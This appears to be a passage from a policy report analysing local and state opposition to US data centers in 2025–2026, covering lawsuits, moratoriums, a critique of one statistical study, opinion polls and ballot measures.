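In the summer of 2025, the developer Related Digital asked Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of 2,277 people, to rezone land for a data center for Oracle and OpenAI. The planning commission rejected the request, and on September 10 the township board also voted 4 to 1 against it. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* reports that Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later.

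The suit accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably keeping out a legitimate land use. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, told Planet Detroit (2025) that the township was vulnerable because it had no industrial areas. Its insurance for zoning cases covered only $500,000, including legal fees, according to The Sun Times News' *An inside glimpse at a no win decision for Saline Township leaders*. One resident recalled the township's lawyers mentioning a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. That would be about $22,000 per Saline Township resident. Lucas called such an outcome rare but possible.

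The two sides filed a settlement on October 15, five weeks after the board's refusal, and the project went ahead. Related Digital agreed to:

- pay $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects
- use no water for cooling
- keep noise to 55 decibels
- preserve about 200 acres of the site as farmland, wetlands and open space

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby, asked to join the case, arguing that the board had not voted in public to settle. A judge denied her request, but by then Haushalter and others had filed a separate suit, Planet Detroit reported.

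The next dispute was over taxes. Oracle raised the project's stated value and asked for a tax break worth $147 million. In July 2026 the board first approved a break about a ninth that size (Gardner, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*). Days later, on July 17, it granted the full request, based on a value of $43 billion instead of $4.8 billion (Meerschaert, 2026, *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle*). The tax break is worth about ten times the $14 million in payments the township had secured in the settlement.

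In August, Haushalter and an attorney asked the State Tax Commission to deny the tax break. They argued that state law required a public hearing before the township created the special district that made the project eligible. The township had scheduled one for September 10, 2025, but dropped it after refusing the rezoning that night, then created the district in October anyway. Haushalter and the attorney also argued that a new hearing could not fix the mistake, because an applicant must file within six months of starting construction. Oracle's application gave a start date of February 6, so that period had ended six days before they sent their letter, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026). Denying the tax break would make the project more expensive but probably would not stop it, since the buildings are already going up.

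Saline's township trustees voted against the project but later settled because the law and the township's finances favored the developer. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) instead presents the case as a corporation overriding a vote by residents. Opponents persuaded the trustees but didn't stop the project, although their objections probably explain the limits on noise and water. The case also complicates the trackers' counts, because a list that ended on September 30, 2025, could have recorded the $7 billion project as blocked or delayed two weeks before the settlement revived it.

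### How groups learn from each other

Campaigns often begin with people who live near one site and then expand. The Apex campaign's coalition opposed hyperscale data centers throughout Wake County. In Wisconsin, homeowners in Fredonia and Saukville formed a joint group, the Responsible Energy Alliance, which works with an older group, the Protect Fredonia Coalition. Such an alliance can share the cost of lawyers and experts and deal with a power line or water source that crosses town boundaries.

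National organizations can pass on experience between groups that are far apart. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups that opposes unrestricted data center construction, Rogelberg reports. Experts told Fortune that the opposition is organic. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a data center project in Utah, has claimed that national opponents receive money from Chinese entities, but there is little evidence for this. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch expects groups to rely more on lawyers and less on protests as they gain experience.

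Some groups now also write rules themselves. In Archbald, Pennsylvania, residents urged the borough council to drop its proposed data center zoning and adopt a stricter version they had drafted. Other towns can easily copy such rules, but they may not work under another state's laws. A Michigan township that removed data centers from its zoning altogether, as Peculiar, Missouri, did, could face the same kind of lawsuit as Saline. Allowing them in one small, suitable area might be safer.

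Social media and online petitions spread news of these methods quickly, but they also spread mistakes, such as the exaggerated cancer claims about Amazon's data center in Oregon. If a group repeats a claim like this, the developer can easily refute it, which can weaken the group's sounder objections.

### Violence

Nearly all of this opposition is peaceful, but there were two violent incidents in the first half of 2026. In Indianapolis, after a city councilor backed a $500 million project there, someone fired 13 shots at the councilor's house and left a note reading "no data centers." In San Francisco, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. According to a federal affidavit, he had written about the danger AI poses to humanity, so he seems to have been motivated by fear of AI itself rather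 than a dispute over a building site. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*, which describes both attacks, does not connect either to any of the hundreds of local opposition groups.

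## Under what conditions do local restrictions work?

A local restriction is most likely to affect a data center if the council adopts it before the developer applies for permits. Many councils act later, and their restrictions cover only future projects. In a national study, Miklian found that far fewer projects had started construction in counties that adopted a restriction early. Most of that gap comes from the projects' ages, and the rest could be due to chance.

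Whether a restriction has worked also depends on what residents wanted. Some want to keep a project out, while others want better terms or time to study it. Miklian therefore treats adopting a restriction as separate from applying it to a particular project, and from delaying that project, stopping it permanently, or approving it on changed terms. Councils in Birmingham, Alabama, and Independence, Missouri, adopted restrictions that did not apply to the projects that residents were fighting.

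### Two pauses that spared the disputed project

An affiliate of the AI cloud company Nebius began buying land in Birmingham's Oxmoor Valley on October 1, 2025, before the public knew of its plan for a 300 MW data center. On December 16, the city council proposed a nine-month pause on new data center applications. On January 13, it postponed the vote so the zoning board could study the proposal. Nebius applied to build on January 26, and the council adopted a pause 36 days later, on March 3, according to WBHM's *Battle against Oxmoor Valley data center fizzles but residents left with concerns* (2026).

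Birmingham's 180-day pause covered large new or expanding data centers, but not those under 20 MW. Bowser reported in The Birmingham Times that it exempted developments with completed permits, including the Nebius project. WBHM reported that Nebius had only filed for its demolition and building permits, which may be a weaker legal position where filing alone gives a developer no vested right. The city chose not to test that question in court. Mayor Randall Woodfin said it had already lost two lawsuits in similar situations.

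An earlier vote would probably have delayed Nebius without stopping it. A pause adopted on January 13 would have come before any application. But the site's zoning already allowed a data center, and Nebius's affiliate spent about $90 million on land in all, so Nebius had good reason to wait and apply under whatever rules came next.

Opponents also tried to block the project's power equipment. Nebius had asked for special exceptions to build a substation and a switching station. Each request needed four votes from the five zoning board members present, and both fell short. The city attorney then concluded that neither facility met the zoning code's definition of a utility substation, so Nebius did not need the exceptions.

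On June 9, Birmingham's city council adopted 20 requirements for future hyperscale projects, including standards for setbacks, water use and noise, according to Yellowhammer News' *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*. They will apply to Nebius only if it expands its plans. Residents wanted stronger rules, but one council member feared that companies with permitted data centers would use another four-week delay to request expansions under the old rules, Government Technology reported. Another member told Alabama Political Reporter (2026) that the city could not ban data centers completely because it must allow any legal land use somewhere.

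Independence acted even later in the process. According to the City of Independence (2025), the land had been zoned industrial since 2022, and Nebius completed its purchase of 398 acres on December 5, 2025. The radio station KCUR (2026) reported in February that Nebius already had the permissions it needed, so opponents focused on its tax incentives, hoping that Nebius would go elsewhere without them. The council approved the incentives in March, with only the mayor and the member for the affected district voting against, according to KCUR. By the start of June, Nebius had broken ground on the campus, which has a planned capacity of about 800 MW. In July, the council adopted a 180-day pause that exempts the Nebius project by name.

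Most moratoriums do not spell out exemptions like these. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito 2026) examined the text of 348 moratoriums, mostly on data centers, and found that 22.7% contained any exemption and 4.6% exempted applications already filed. A moratorium without such exemptions does not necessarily stop current projects, because a pause on "new applications" does not affect pending ones and vested rights still apply. Bommarito treats the missing exemptions as a legal weakness.

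### How Miklian's study works

Miklian merged four public sources into an inventory of 2,191 data center projects and assigned all but 35 of them to a county. The data on restrictions come from Moratorium Nation, a dataset that Bommarito, a legal researcher, compiled with help from AI research agents. Miklian removed measures that were still pending or did not mention data centers, which left 603 restrictions in 445 counties, adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026.

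The dataset was much smaller in April, when it held 222 moratoriums on data centers, renewable energy and batteries. Moratorium Nation (2026) lists 24 of those as only pending or proposed. Part of the later growth could have come from better searching, because the compilers ran a systematic search from May to July. But the number of restrictions from 2025 hardly changed, with 59 in the April version and 58 in Miklian's data. If better searching had caused most of the growth, it should also have found many more restrictions from 2025.

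The dataset still has errors and gaps. Its compilers flagged 234 of the 603 records for further checking. *Missouri Moratoria*, one of its state pages, labels the St. Charles moratorium "Replaced" but also says that it is active and has no final replacement. Moratorium Nation's *Known gaps and limitations* (2026) warns that the list favors places with online records and local newspapers and should be read as a minimum.

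To study timing, Miklian arranged the data by county and month. Each county has one entry per month until it adopts its first restriction and leaves the sample. Counties where a developer has recently announced a project can then be compared with other counties in the same calendar month. The nationwide surge of 2026 affects both groups, so it should not distort the comparison.

### When counties act

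On average, about one county in 1,000 adopted its first restriction in a given month. In the six months that begin with a project announcement, the monthly chance of adoption was 1.76 percentage points higher than in the comparison months. It was 0.38 points higher in the next six months, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.49 points higher from the twelfth month onward.

An extra 1.76 percentage points a month adds up to about 10 percentage points over six months. The raw figure is similar, with 33 of the 274 counties in this part of the study (12%) adopting their first restriction in that period. Counties that respond to an announcement therefore tend to do so quickly, but about seven in eight counties adopted no restriction in those six months.

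Miklian concludes that restrictions adopted in the first six months are more effective than later ones. The timing result cannot support this, because it measures when councils act, not what happens to the projects. The paper's main construction comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares projects with an early restriction to all others, including those that never faced a restriction.

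More than half of the counties that adopted a restriction, 256 of 445, had no recorded project. Some were probably preparing for one. An official in Northville, Michigan, said the city had watched events in neighboring places and chose to act early, according to Bommarito. Others may have been reacting to a rumor or a confidential proposal that the inventory missed. Counties with a recorded project were still much more likely to adopt a restriction: 27% did, compared with 10% of counties without one.

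It is hard to know whether acting this early keeps developers away. Only nine counties had their first recorded project after adopting a restriction. That low number is consistent with restrictions deterring developers, but most of the early restrictions were less than a year old, and many of the counties that adopted them may never have interested a developer. Miklian's conclusion that communities succeed more often when they act in advance is plausible, but the study does not test it directly.

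### Did early restrictions reduce construction?

For the construction comparison, Miklian used the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. A project counted as having an early restriction if any local government in its county adopted one in the announcement month or the next five months.

| Projects | Number | Construction started by October 2026 | Share started | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
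|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 | 47% | – |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 | 16% | 7.9 points lower |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 | 24% | 1.4 points lower |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 1 | 3% | 20.2 points lower |

The raw gap between 47% and 16% is misleading because most projects with an early restriction were new. Developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so they had at most ten months to start building.

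An example with partly invented numbers shows how much the age of projects can matter. Suppose restrictions have no effect, and construction has started on 12% of the projects announced in 2026 and 60% of older ones. The group with early restrictions has 86 new projects and 24 older ones, so construction would have started on about 22% of them. If the other group has 200 new projects and 588 older ones, its share would be about 48%. The difference in age alone would produce a gap of about 25 points.

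Miklian adjusts the estimate by comparing projects announced in the same month and accounting for differences in size. This reduces the gap from 31 percentage points to 7.9, or about nine fewer starts among the 110 projects. The 95% interval runs from 16.75 points lower to 1.99 points higher, or from about 18 fewer starts to two more. A modest reduction is more likely than an increase, but the evidence is also consistent with no effect. Miklian also tried windows of three, nine and twelve months. Each estimate was negative, and each interval included zero.

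Some of the 110 projects were never subject to the restriction they were matched with. Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county, but a city's pause does not apply outside the city limits. Only 39 of the 175 matches involve a county's rule, while 80 involve a city's. Miklian also counts the Nebius campus in Independence as having an early restriction, although it was exempt. Removing it increases the estimated reduction to 8.8 points. These errors probably hide part of any real effect, because they include projects that the restriction could not have stopped.

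Cancellations cause an error in the opposite direction. Developers had canceled 24 of the 110 projects, and a canceled project counts as one that has not started. Ten were canceled before the restriction, so the restriction can't have caused the cancellation, yet all ten make early restrictions look more effective. The restriction came first for eight, and both happened in the same month for the other six. This order is uncertain, because nine of the cancellation dates are the dates of reports, and the developers may have given up earlier.

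A developer may withdraw before or after a local government adopts a restriction. Howell Township, Michigan, adopted a six-month moratorium in response to a $1 billion campus, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request, Bommarito reports. In St. Charles, the developer of a roughly $1 billion project withdrew before the council voted on it, according to Moratorium Nation's *Missouri Moratoria* (2026). Opposition to the same project also prompted the city's one-year moratorium. In such cases, the protest may have caused both the withdrawal and the restriction.

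The start dates are also incomplete. Of the 18 projects that had started despite an early restriction, two began before the restriction, one began after it, and 15 have no known start month. For those 15, the data don't show whether the restriction failed or came too late.

### Why did more projects start where residents had organized?

Early restrictions went with less construction where residents had not organized first, the opposite of what Miklian expected. Construction had started on 17 of the 71 projects (24%) in counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, but on one of the 39 (3%) in counties without it. After adjustment, the difference is 18.8 percentage points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

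Miklian suggests that permit applications explain the pattern. An application gives residents something definite to organize against, but it may also exempt the project from a moratorium on new applications, so the pattern need not mean that protest helps developers. Birmingham fits this explanation well. Two weeks after Nebius applied, more than 100 Oxmoor residents met to vote against its plans, and the council adopted its pause three weeks later.

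The projects may also have differed. Residents are more likely to mobilize against a project that has land, money and a named company behind it, and such a project is more likely to be built. A speculative proposal may attract neither protesters nor investors. The councils may have differed too. Officials who restrict data centers without public pressure are probably already skeptical of them and can also refuse a rezoning or a tax abatement, while officials who act only after months of protest may favor the project and write the restriction to let the project continue.

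Poor records are another possible cause. Miklian notes that the counties without recorded opposition also tended to have less local media. With few journalists there, both protests and the start of construction could go unrecorded, which would make these counties look quieter and their restrictions look more effective than they were. The records of opposition are also weak. When language models checked source excerpts for 100 entries in one of the four opposition datasets, they found full support for the named group in seven and partial support in ten.

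Permit filing dates for all 110 projects would help distinguish between these explanations. If Miklian's explanation is right, the difference should mostly disappear among projects whose developers had not yet applied when the restriction took effect. Until someone makes that comparison, residents have little reason to think that organizing hurts their chances, and more reason to find out early whether a proposed restriction would cover the project they oppose.

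### Do restrictions spread, and does local news help?

Miklian's results are much weaker than the "strong proximity spillover effect" between neighboring counties that the abstract describes. The study looked at counties that share an opposition group with a county that had adopted its first restriction in the previous three months. Among neighbors, five of 54 county-months ended in a first restriction, compared with about one in 900 across the whole sample.

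Much of that contrast could arise without counties influencing each other, because neighbors are often in the same state and receive proposals at about the same time. After allowing for such factors, Miklian estimates an increase of 5.76 percentage points a month, with an interval from a 1.22-point decrease to a 12.73-point increase. For counties that share a group but not a border, the estimate is 1.41 points, and its interval also includes zero. Miklian calls the neighbor result inconclusive.

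Individual cases suggest that restrictions probably spread to some extent from one jurisdiction to another. In Georgia, Douglas County adopted a moratorium in March 2025 and DeKalb County followed in July. Bommarito found that at least 23 more Georgia jurisdictions had adopted moratoriums by April 2026, many using similar procedures and giving similar reasons. Local governments may share attorneys and planning consultants, and a developer turned away by one county may try the next. But a wave of proposals across metropolitan Atlanta could also have led many councils to act independently.

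Research on fracking, which releases gas from rock by injecting fluid at high pressure, gives some support to the idea that local restrictions spread between neighboring places. Hall, Shultz and Stephenson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Local Fracking Bans*, found that decisions on bans in western New York townships were related to those of nearby townships. This doesn't prove that townships copied each other, because neighbors also share geology and other local conditions.

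The evidence on local news is indirect as well. Journalists had reported on a county's first project by the month it was announced in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets, compared with 40% of those with fewer. Residents had also taken action by then in 22 of 95 counties with coverage and 9 of 96 without it. But over the next five months, counties with coverage adopted restrictions at almost the same rate as those without it (11 of 82 compared with 10 of 82).

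Miklian concludes that communities are more likely to succeed where local media are strong. News coverage may well help residents organize, although journalists also cover projects because people are protesting. The conclusion also requires that organizing stops construction, but in the study's own comparison, counties with recorded opposition had more construction starts.

### From a pause to permanent rules

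A moratorium is temporary, so its lasting effect depends on what replaces it. Social Circle, Georgia, adopted a 90-day moratorium in September 2025, extended it once, and by January had a permanent rule requiring a special use permit. Mason, Michigan, took less than five weeks to write new zoning and lift its moratorium. But the 90-day moratoriums in Douglas and Troup counties, Georgia, appear to have expired without new rules. If so, residents gained little beyond the delay.

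Permanent rules can be demanding. Bommarito reports that White County, Indiana, allows generator testing only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. and requires a 20-year guarantee of nearby homeowners' property values.

A local government may be able to change its rules without pausing applications. Virginia's Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the state's zoning laws gave Fairfax County no power to impose a moratorium. Loudoun County, also in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully adopt a moratorium. In March 2025, its supervisors instead ended by-right approval in key industrial districts. As in Birmingham, applications already filed stayed under the old rules.

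Evidence from renewable energy suggests that the content of permanent rules matters most when officials intend them to keep projects out. *Go slow to go fast?* (2025), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory review of research on permitting for large solar projects, and to some extent wind, concludes that differences in local rules explain little of the variation in outcomes except where the rules have that purpose. More of the difficulty arises as officials carry out the permitting process, which opponents often use to turn their objections into legal action.

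Setbacks, which require a minimum distance from homes or property lines, can exclude a lot of land without a formal ban. *Impact of Siting Ordinances on Land Availability for Wind and Solar Development* estimates that applying existing local setbacks nationwide could reduce the available wind resource by up to 87% and the solar resource by up to 38%. A data center needs much less land than a wind farm, so the same setback would probably exclude fewer sites. But a permanent setback that no available site can meet would stop more projects than a six-month pause.

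### Comparison with wind farms and fracking

Opposition to wind farms was about as common as opposition to data centers is now. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) found opposition to 197 of 1,184 American wind projects from 2000 to 2016, or 17%. Heatmap's figure for data centers in 2025 was about one in eight. The share of wind projects facing opposition rose from 13% in the first half of the period to 19% in the second. Opposed projects were also larger, averaging 110 MW compared with 70 MW for the rest.

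Wind opponents went to court over 68% of the projects they opposed and sought new laws or local rules against 56%. They held physical protests against 37%, and the median protest had 23 people. A small group can apparently sustain a campaign if it has legal means to oppose a project.

The wind study also shows how easily researchers can miss successful opposition. Its American data overrepresented projects close to completion. When Stokes and colleagues checked another list, they found 25 opposed projects missing from their own, and developers had canceled all but one of them. Miklian's inventory includes canceled projects, but it can't include those that developers dropped before announcing them.

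Restrictions on data centers have multiplied much faster than those on renewable energy. Webb and Norman (2026), in *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States*, counted at least 888 state and local restrictions on renewable projects by the end of 2025, built up over more than a decade. Local governments adopted more than 500 restrictions on data centers in the first ten months of 2026 alone.

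One reason may be that few residents profit directly from a data center. Stokes and colleagues found less opposition to wind projects with some community ownership, which usually share their profits locally. Research cited by Miklian found that New York residents were more likely to win a fracking ban where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases. A data center developer may buy its whole site from a handful of owners, so most neighbors would lose no payment if the council refused the project.

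Geography may also explain why so many counties act before they have a project. In New York, towns above the Utica shale, a gas-bearing rock formation, were more likely to restrict fracking (Walsh, Bird and Heintzelman, 2015, *What Factors Drive Local Regulation of Fracking?*). Companies can drill only where there is gas, so many towns never had to consider restrictions. A data center can go almost anywhere with enough land, power and network access, so a council that has seen one proposed in the next county has reason to prepare its own rules.

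## How did voters, states and Washington respond?

In August 2025 American voters were evenly divided about living near a data center, and a year later three-quarters opposed it. In November 2026 voters chose restrictions in almost every local vote on the issue. State legislators filed hundreds of bills early in 2026, but no statewide pause took effect until July. Federal policy has mostly favored faster construction.

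### How far opinion moved

Heatmap Pro asked voters the same question four times in a year, so its polls show the trend best. In August 2025, about 43% said they would support a new data center near where they live and 42% said they would oppose it. Opposition then rose to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Strong support fell from 13% to 4%. The August 2026 poll surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message and had a margin of error of 2.3 points, far too small to explain the 33-point rise in opposition.

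Heatmap sells data on local opposition, but pollsters without that commercial interest also found opposition rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens opposed new data centers in their area in June and July 2026, up from 49% in February and March. In another poll, opposition to a data center within 3 miles of home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*. Change Research (2026) asked about construction nationwide and found that opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 53% in April 2026, while support fell from 45% to about 36%.

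The polls differ more on how many people are opposed. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reported that 71% of Gallup's respondents in March 2026 opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Annenberg's figure that month was 49%. The main difference between the polls is that Annenberg's respondents could answer "neither," while Gallup's had to choose between degrees of favoring and opposing. Among people who took a side, the two results are almost identical.

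Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found much less opposition than Gallup or Annenberg did. In its poll, 38% of respondents said they would support a data center near their home and 34% said they would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

| Poll | Date | Location asked about | Opposed | In favor | Opposed, among those who took a side |
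|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | August 2025 | Near where you live | 42% | 43% | 49% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | In your area | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | In your area | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners | Published June 2026 | Near your home | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | In your area | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Poll in the Washington Examiner | July 2026 | Within 3 miles of home | 41% | 24% | 63% |

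Milltown's result remains well below those of the other 2026 polls in the last column, so neutral answers don't explain the difference. Yet the same respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers by 49% to 16%. Some apparently would accept a data center nearby but want the government to slow development first.

Most opponents have little direct experience of data centers. In the Milltown poll, only 8% of respondents were sure they lived near one, and another 15% thought they might, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). The headline wrongly treats the 8% who knew they lived near a data center as everyone who did. The same article cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of one, so many people evidently haven't noticed the data center in their area. That is some evidence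 against the worst fears about noise, but little evidence about electricity bills, which can rise for people who live hundreds of miles away.

Dislike of AI doesn't seem to have caused the recent rise in opposition. In Annenberg's polls, expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed while opposition to local data centers grew by 12 points. Frequent AI users opposed data centers almost as often as people who never used AI (60% compared with 64%).

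AI may still explain part of the hostility to data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* reports that a poll of 2,007 adults in August 2026 found majority support for building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but less support for building them to train AI models. But when Change Research asked its question with and without mentioning AI, national support differed by only two points. Both results would make sense if people assume that a data center is for AI unless the pollster names another use.

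### Opposition in both parties

Republicans oppose nearby data centers too, though by smaller margins than Democrats. In Heatmap's August 2026 poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. Annenberg found that 54% of Republicans, 53% of independents and 69% of Democrats were opposed.

The gap between the parties may be growing. In the poll that asked about a 3-mile distance, it widened from 7 to 20 percentage points between January and July 2026. Opposition rose from 33% to 53% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and from 26% to 33% among Trump voters.

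The places where opponents have stopped projects lean Republican. Carbon Direct found that nearly two-thirds of the blocked investment in its dataset was in counties that Trump won in 2024. Counties that he won by more than 15 points had 23 of the 46 projects and $99 billion of the announced value. Strongly Democratic counties had nine projects and $29 billion.

The location of blocked investment is weaker evidence of Republican opposition than the polls. Trump carried more than four-fifths of American counties, and developers look for large, cheap sites, which are often in rural areas that vote Republican. Even if Republicans and Democrats fought data centers equally hard, most of the blocked investment could still be in Republican counties. A fair test would compare the share of proposed projects that opponents stopped in each kind of county. The finding does show that opponents can stop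 projects in Republican counties.

### From utility commissions to governors' races

Data centers first became a visible issue in state elections in November 2025, mainly because of electricity prices. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after promising to make data centers pay their share of power costs. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill won after promising to freeze utility rates. Fortune (2025) judged that the issue had resonated with voters but noted that no exit polls showed whether it had decided their votes. Democrats did well in many races that night, so these two victories are weak evidence that data centers swayed voters.

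Georgia's result is more informative, because voters there were choosing members of the commission that regulates electricity rates. Democrats won two of its five seats, which Republicans had long controlled. But a costly nuclear plant had also raised Georgians' bills, so data centers were not the only reason to be angry with the commission. A year later Democrats won a third seat, which gave them a majority, according to the opinion article *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

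Several winners in November 2026 had gone further and called for statewide pauses, including the governors-elect of Georgia, Maine and Texas. Ruddock also reports that political committees favorable to the AI industry spent millions of dollars with little success. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. But people can name many major factors at once, and Ruddock acknowledges that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. The local ballot questions are better evidence because people voted directly on data centers.

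### The ballot questions of November 3, 2026

Miklian identified 42 local votes on data centers, in 39 jurisdictions across eight states. Of these, 32 were binding and ten were advisory. The restrictive side won all 42, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%.

| What the question proposed | Effect | Questions | Restrictive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban, a moratorium or conditions on developers | Binding | 26 | Yes |
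| Permission for a development or project arrangement | Binding | 6 | No |
| Support for restrictions | Advisory | 3 | Yes |
| Support for development | Advisory | 7 | No |

Voters had to answer "yes" to restrict data centers on 29 questions and "no" on 13, so a general habit of approving or rejecting ballot measures can't explain the results.

The binding votes included four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, and a land-use question in Boulder City, Nevada, where protests had earlier led officials to postpone a hearing. Voters in ten Ohio cities and villages also decided on charter amendments backed by the group Conserve Ohio, and all ten passed. Such an amendment can last longer than a council's moratorium, because changing a charter normally takes another public vote. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed letting the council approve AI data centers, but the vote was advisory, so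 the council could still approve them.

These majorities appeared in both Republican and Democratic jurisdictions. Miklian could match 38 of the 39 jurisdictions to their 2024 presidential vote, and 29 of them had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote and the restrictive side won 79.7%. In Granville, Ohio, Harris won 64.7% and the restrictive side won 82.4%.

Miklian's list leaves out at least one defeat for the restrictive side. In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, 325 of 430 voters rejected limits on large industrial developments. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Redbud Consulting count that includes Harwood and lists 44 restrictive results out of 45. Other counts range from nearly 40 measures to 41. The counts differ partly because compilers must decide which measures are about data centers.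 For example, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes voter-approval rules written to stop a data center, even though such rules can apply to other projects.

Harwood voters rejected a charter amendment that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for industrial projects, but a data center there was already well under way. Applied Digital had broken ground on the 160-acre project in September 2025, about three weeks after residents learned of it. Michael Swartz, a resident who led the campaign, had drafted the amendment by January 2026. Because of this timing, rejecting the requirements was not quite the same as approving a new data center. Swartz also says that local authorities hampered the campaign.

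The places that held votes are not a random sample of American towns, because residents often have to collect signatures to get a question on the ballot. That usually takes a dispute and an organized group, so a town whose residents welcome a data center, or have never thought about one, is unlikely to hold a vote. Great Lakes Neighbors United used a petition to get the tax measure on the ballot in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where it passed in April 2026 with 66% of the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents gathered enough signatures to challenge an ordinance that opened 2,600 acres to data centers, MultiState reports.

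However, this selection may not have made the results much more lopsided. Among people who took a side, 72% opposed a local data center in Gallup's national poll and 81% did in Annenberg's latest. The median ballot result of 77.2% falls between the two. The questions in the polls and on the ballots differed, but the votes look roughly in line with national opinion.

### State bills and what became of them

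Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. New Hampshire's proposal would have stopped construction for one year, Oklahoma's until November 2029 and Vermont's until July 2030. Filing a bill takes little support, so these numbers measure legislators' interest better than they measure the risk to developers.

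Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped permits for data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027 and created a council to study them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. Industrial Info Resources reports that she considered a moratorium appropriate but wanted an exemption for a closed mill in rural Franklin County that a developer was turning into a data center.

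The House voted 72 to 65 on April 29 to override the veto, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307*. An override requires two-thirds of those voting, or 92 of 137, so it fell 20 votes short and the bill died. Data Center Watch's statement that Maine "came within one House vote" of a statewide ban is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean one legislator's vote.

Maine may try again to regulate data centers. At least eight towns, including Wells and Wiscasset, passed local restrictions in November, and two legislators plan a new bill for the session that began in December (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). The incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. In early December a state panel recommended draft rules that would remove several incentives developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center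 rules would do*). The draft is still open to public comment.

### New York's pause is narrower than it sounds

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centers on June 4, 2026, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul had said in May that she did not want a "flat-out moratorium." She issued her own moratorium on July 14 instead of signing the bill, and then made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026).

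Governor Hochul's Executive Order 62 covers data centers able to use 50 MW or more, while the bill's threshold is 20 MW. The bill would also create separate electric and water rates for large data centers and set renewable energy targets, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

The order pauses discretionary permits from the state's environmental agency. It does not ban construction or affect local permits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026). A large project that needs no discretionary permit from the agency can still go ahead if the town approves it. The order also exempts applications that the agency had already deemed complete, and data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education.

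Hochul's order sets no end date for the pause, though she describes it as lasting about a year. The pause ends when the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). On December 2 the legislature's stricter bill had not yet reached Hochul, and supporters rallied for her to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

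Texas imposed a different kind of pause weeks after New York. Carbon Direct reports that the state halted approvals of new grid connections for data centers until regulators had audited the projects' power, water, tax and ownership details. This may matter more than a zoning moratorium would, because Texas counties generally cannot zone and even a project that needs no discretionary local approval needs electricity. A developer could still try to avoid the pause by building its own power plant.

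### Grid costs and tax breaks

Other state laws let data centers proceed but try to protect households from the costs. One method is a separate rate class, which lets regulators charge large users for the equipment they need. Oregon's POWER Act, passed in 2025, requires one for data centers that use more than 20 MW. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed the same year, makes users of 75 MW or more contribute to the cost of their grid connections.

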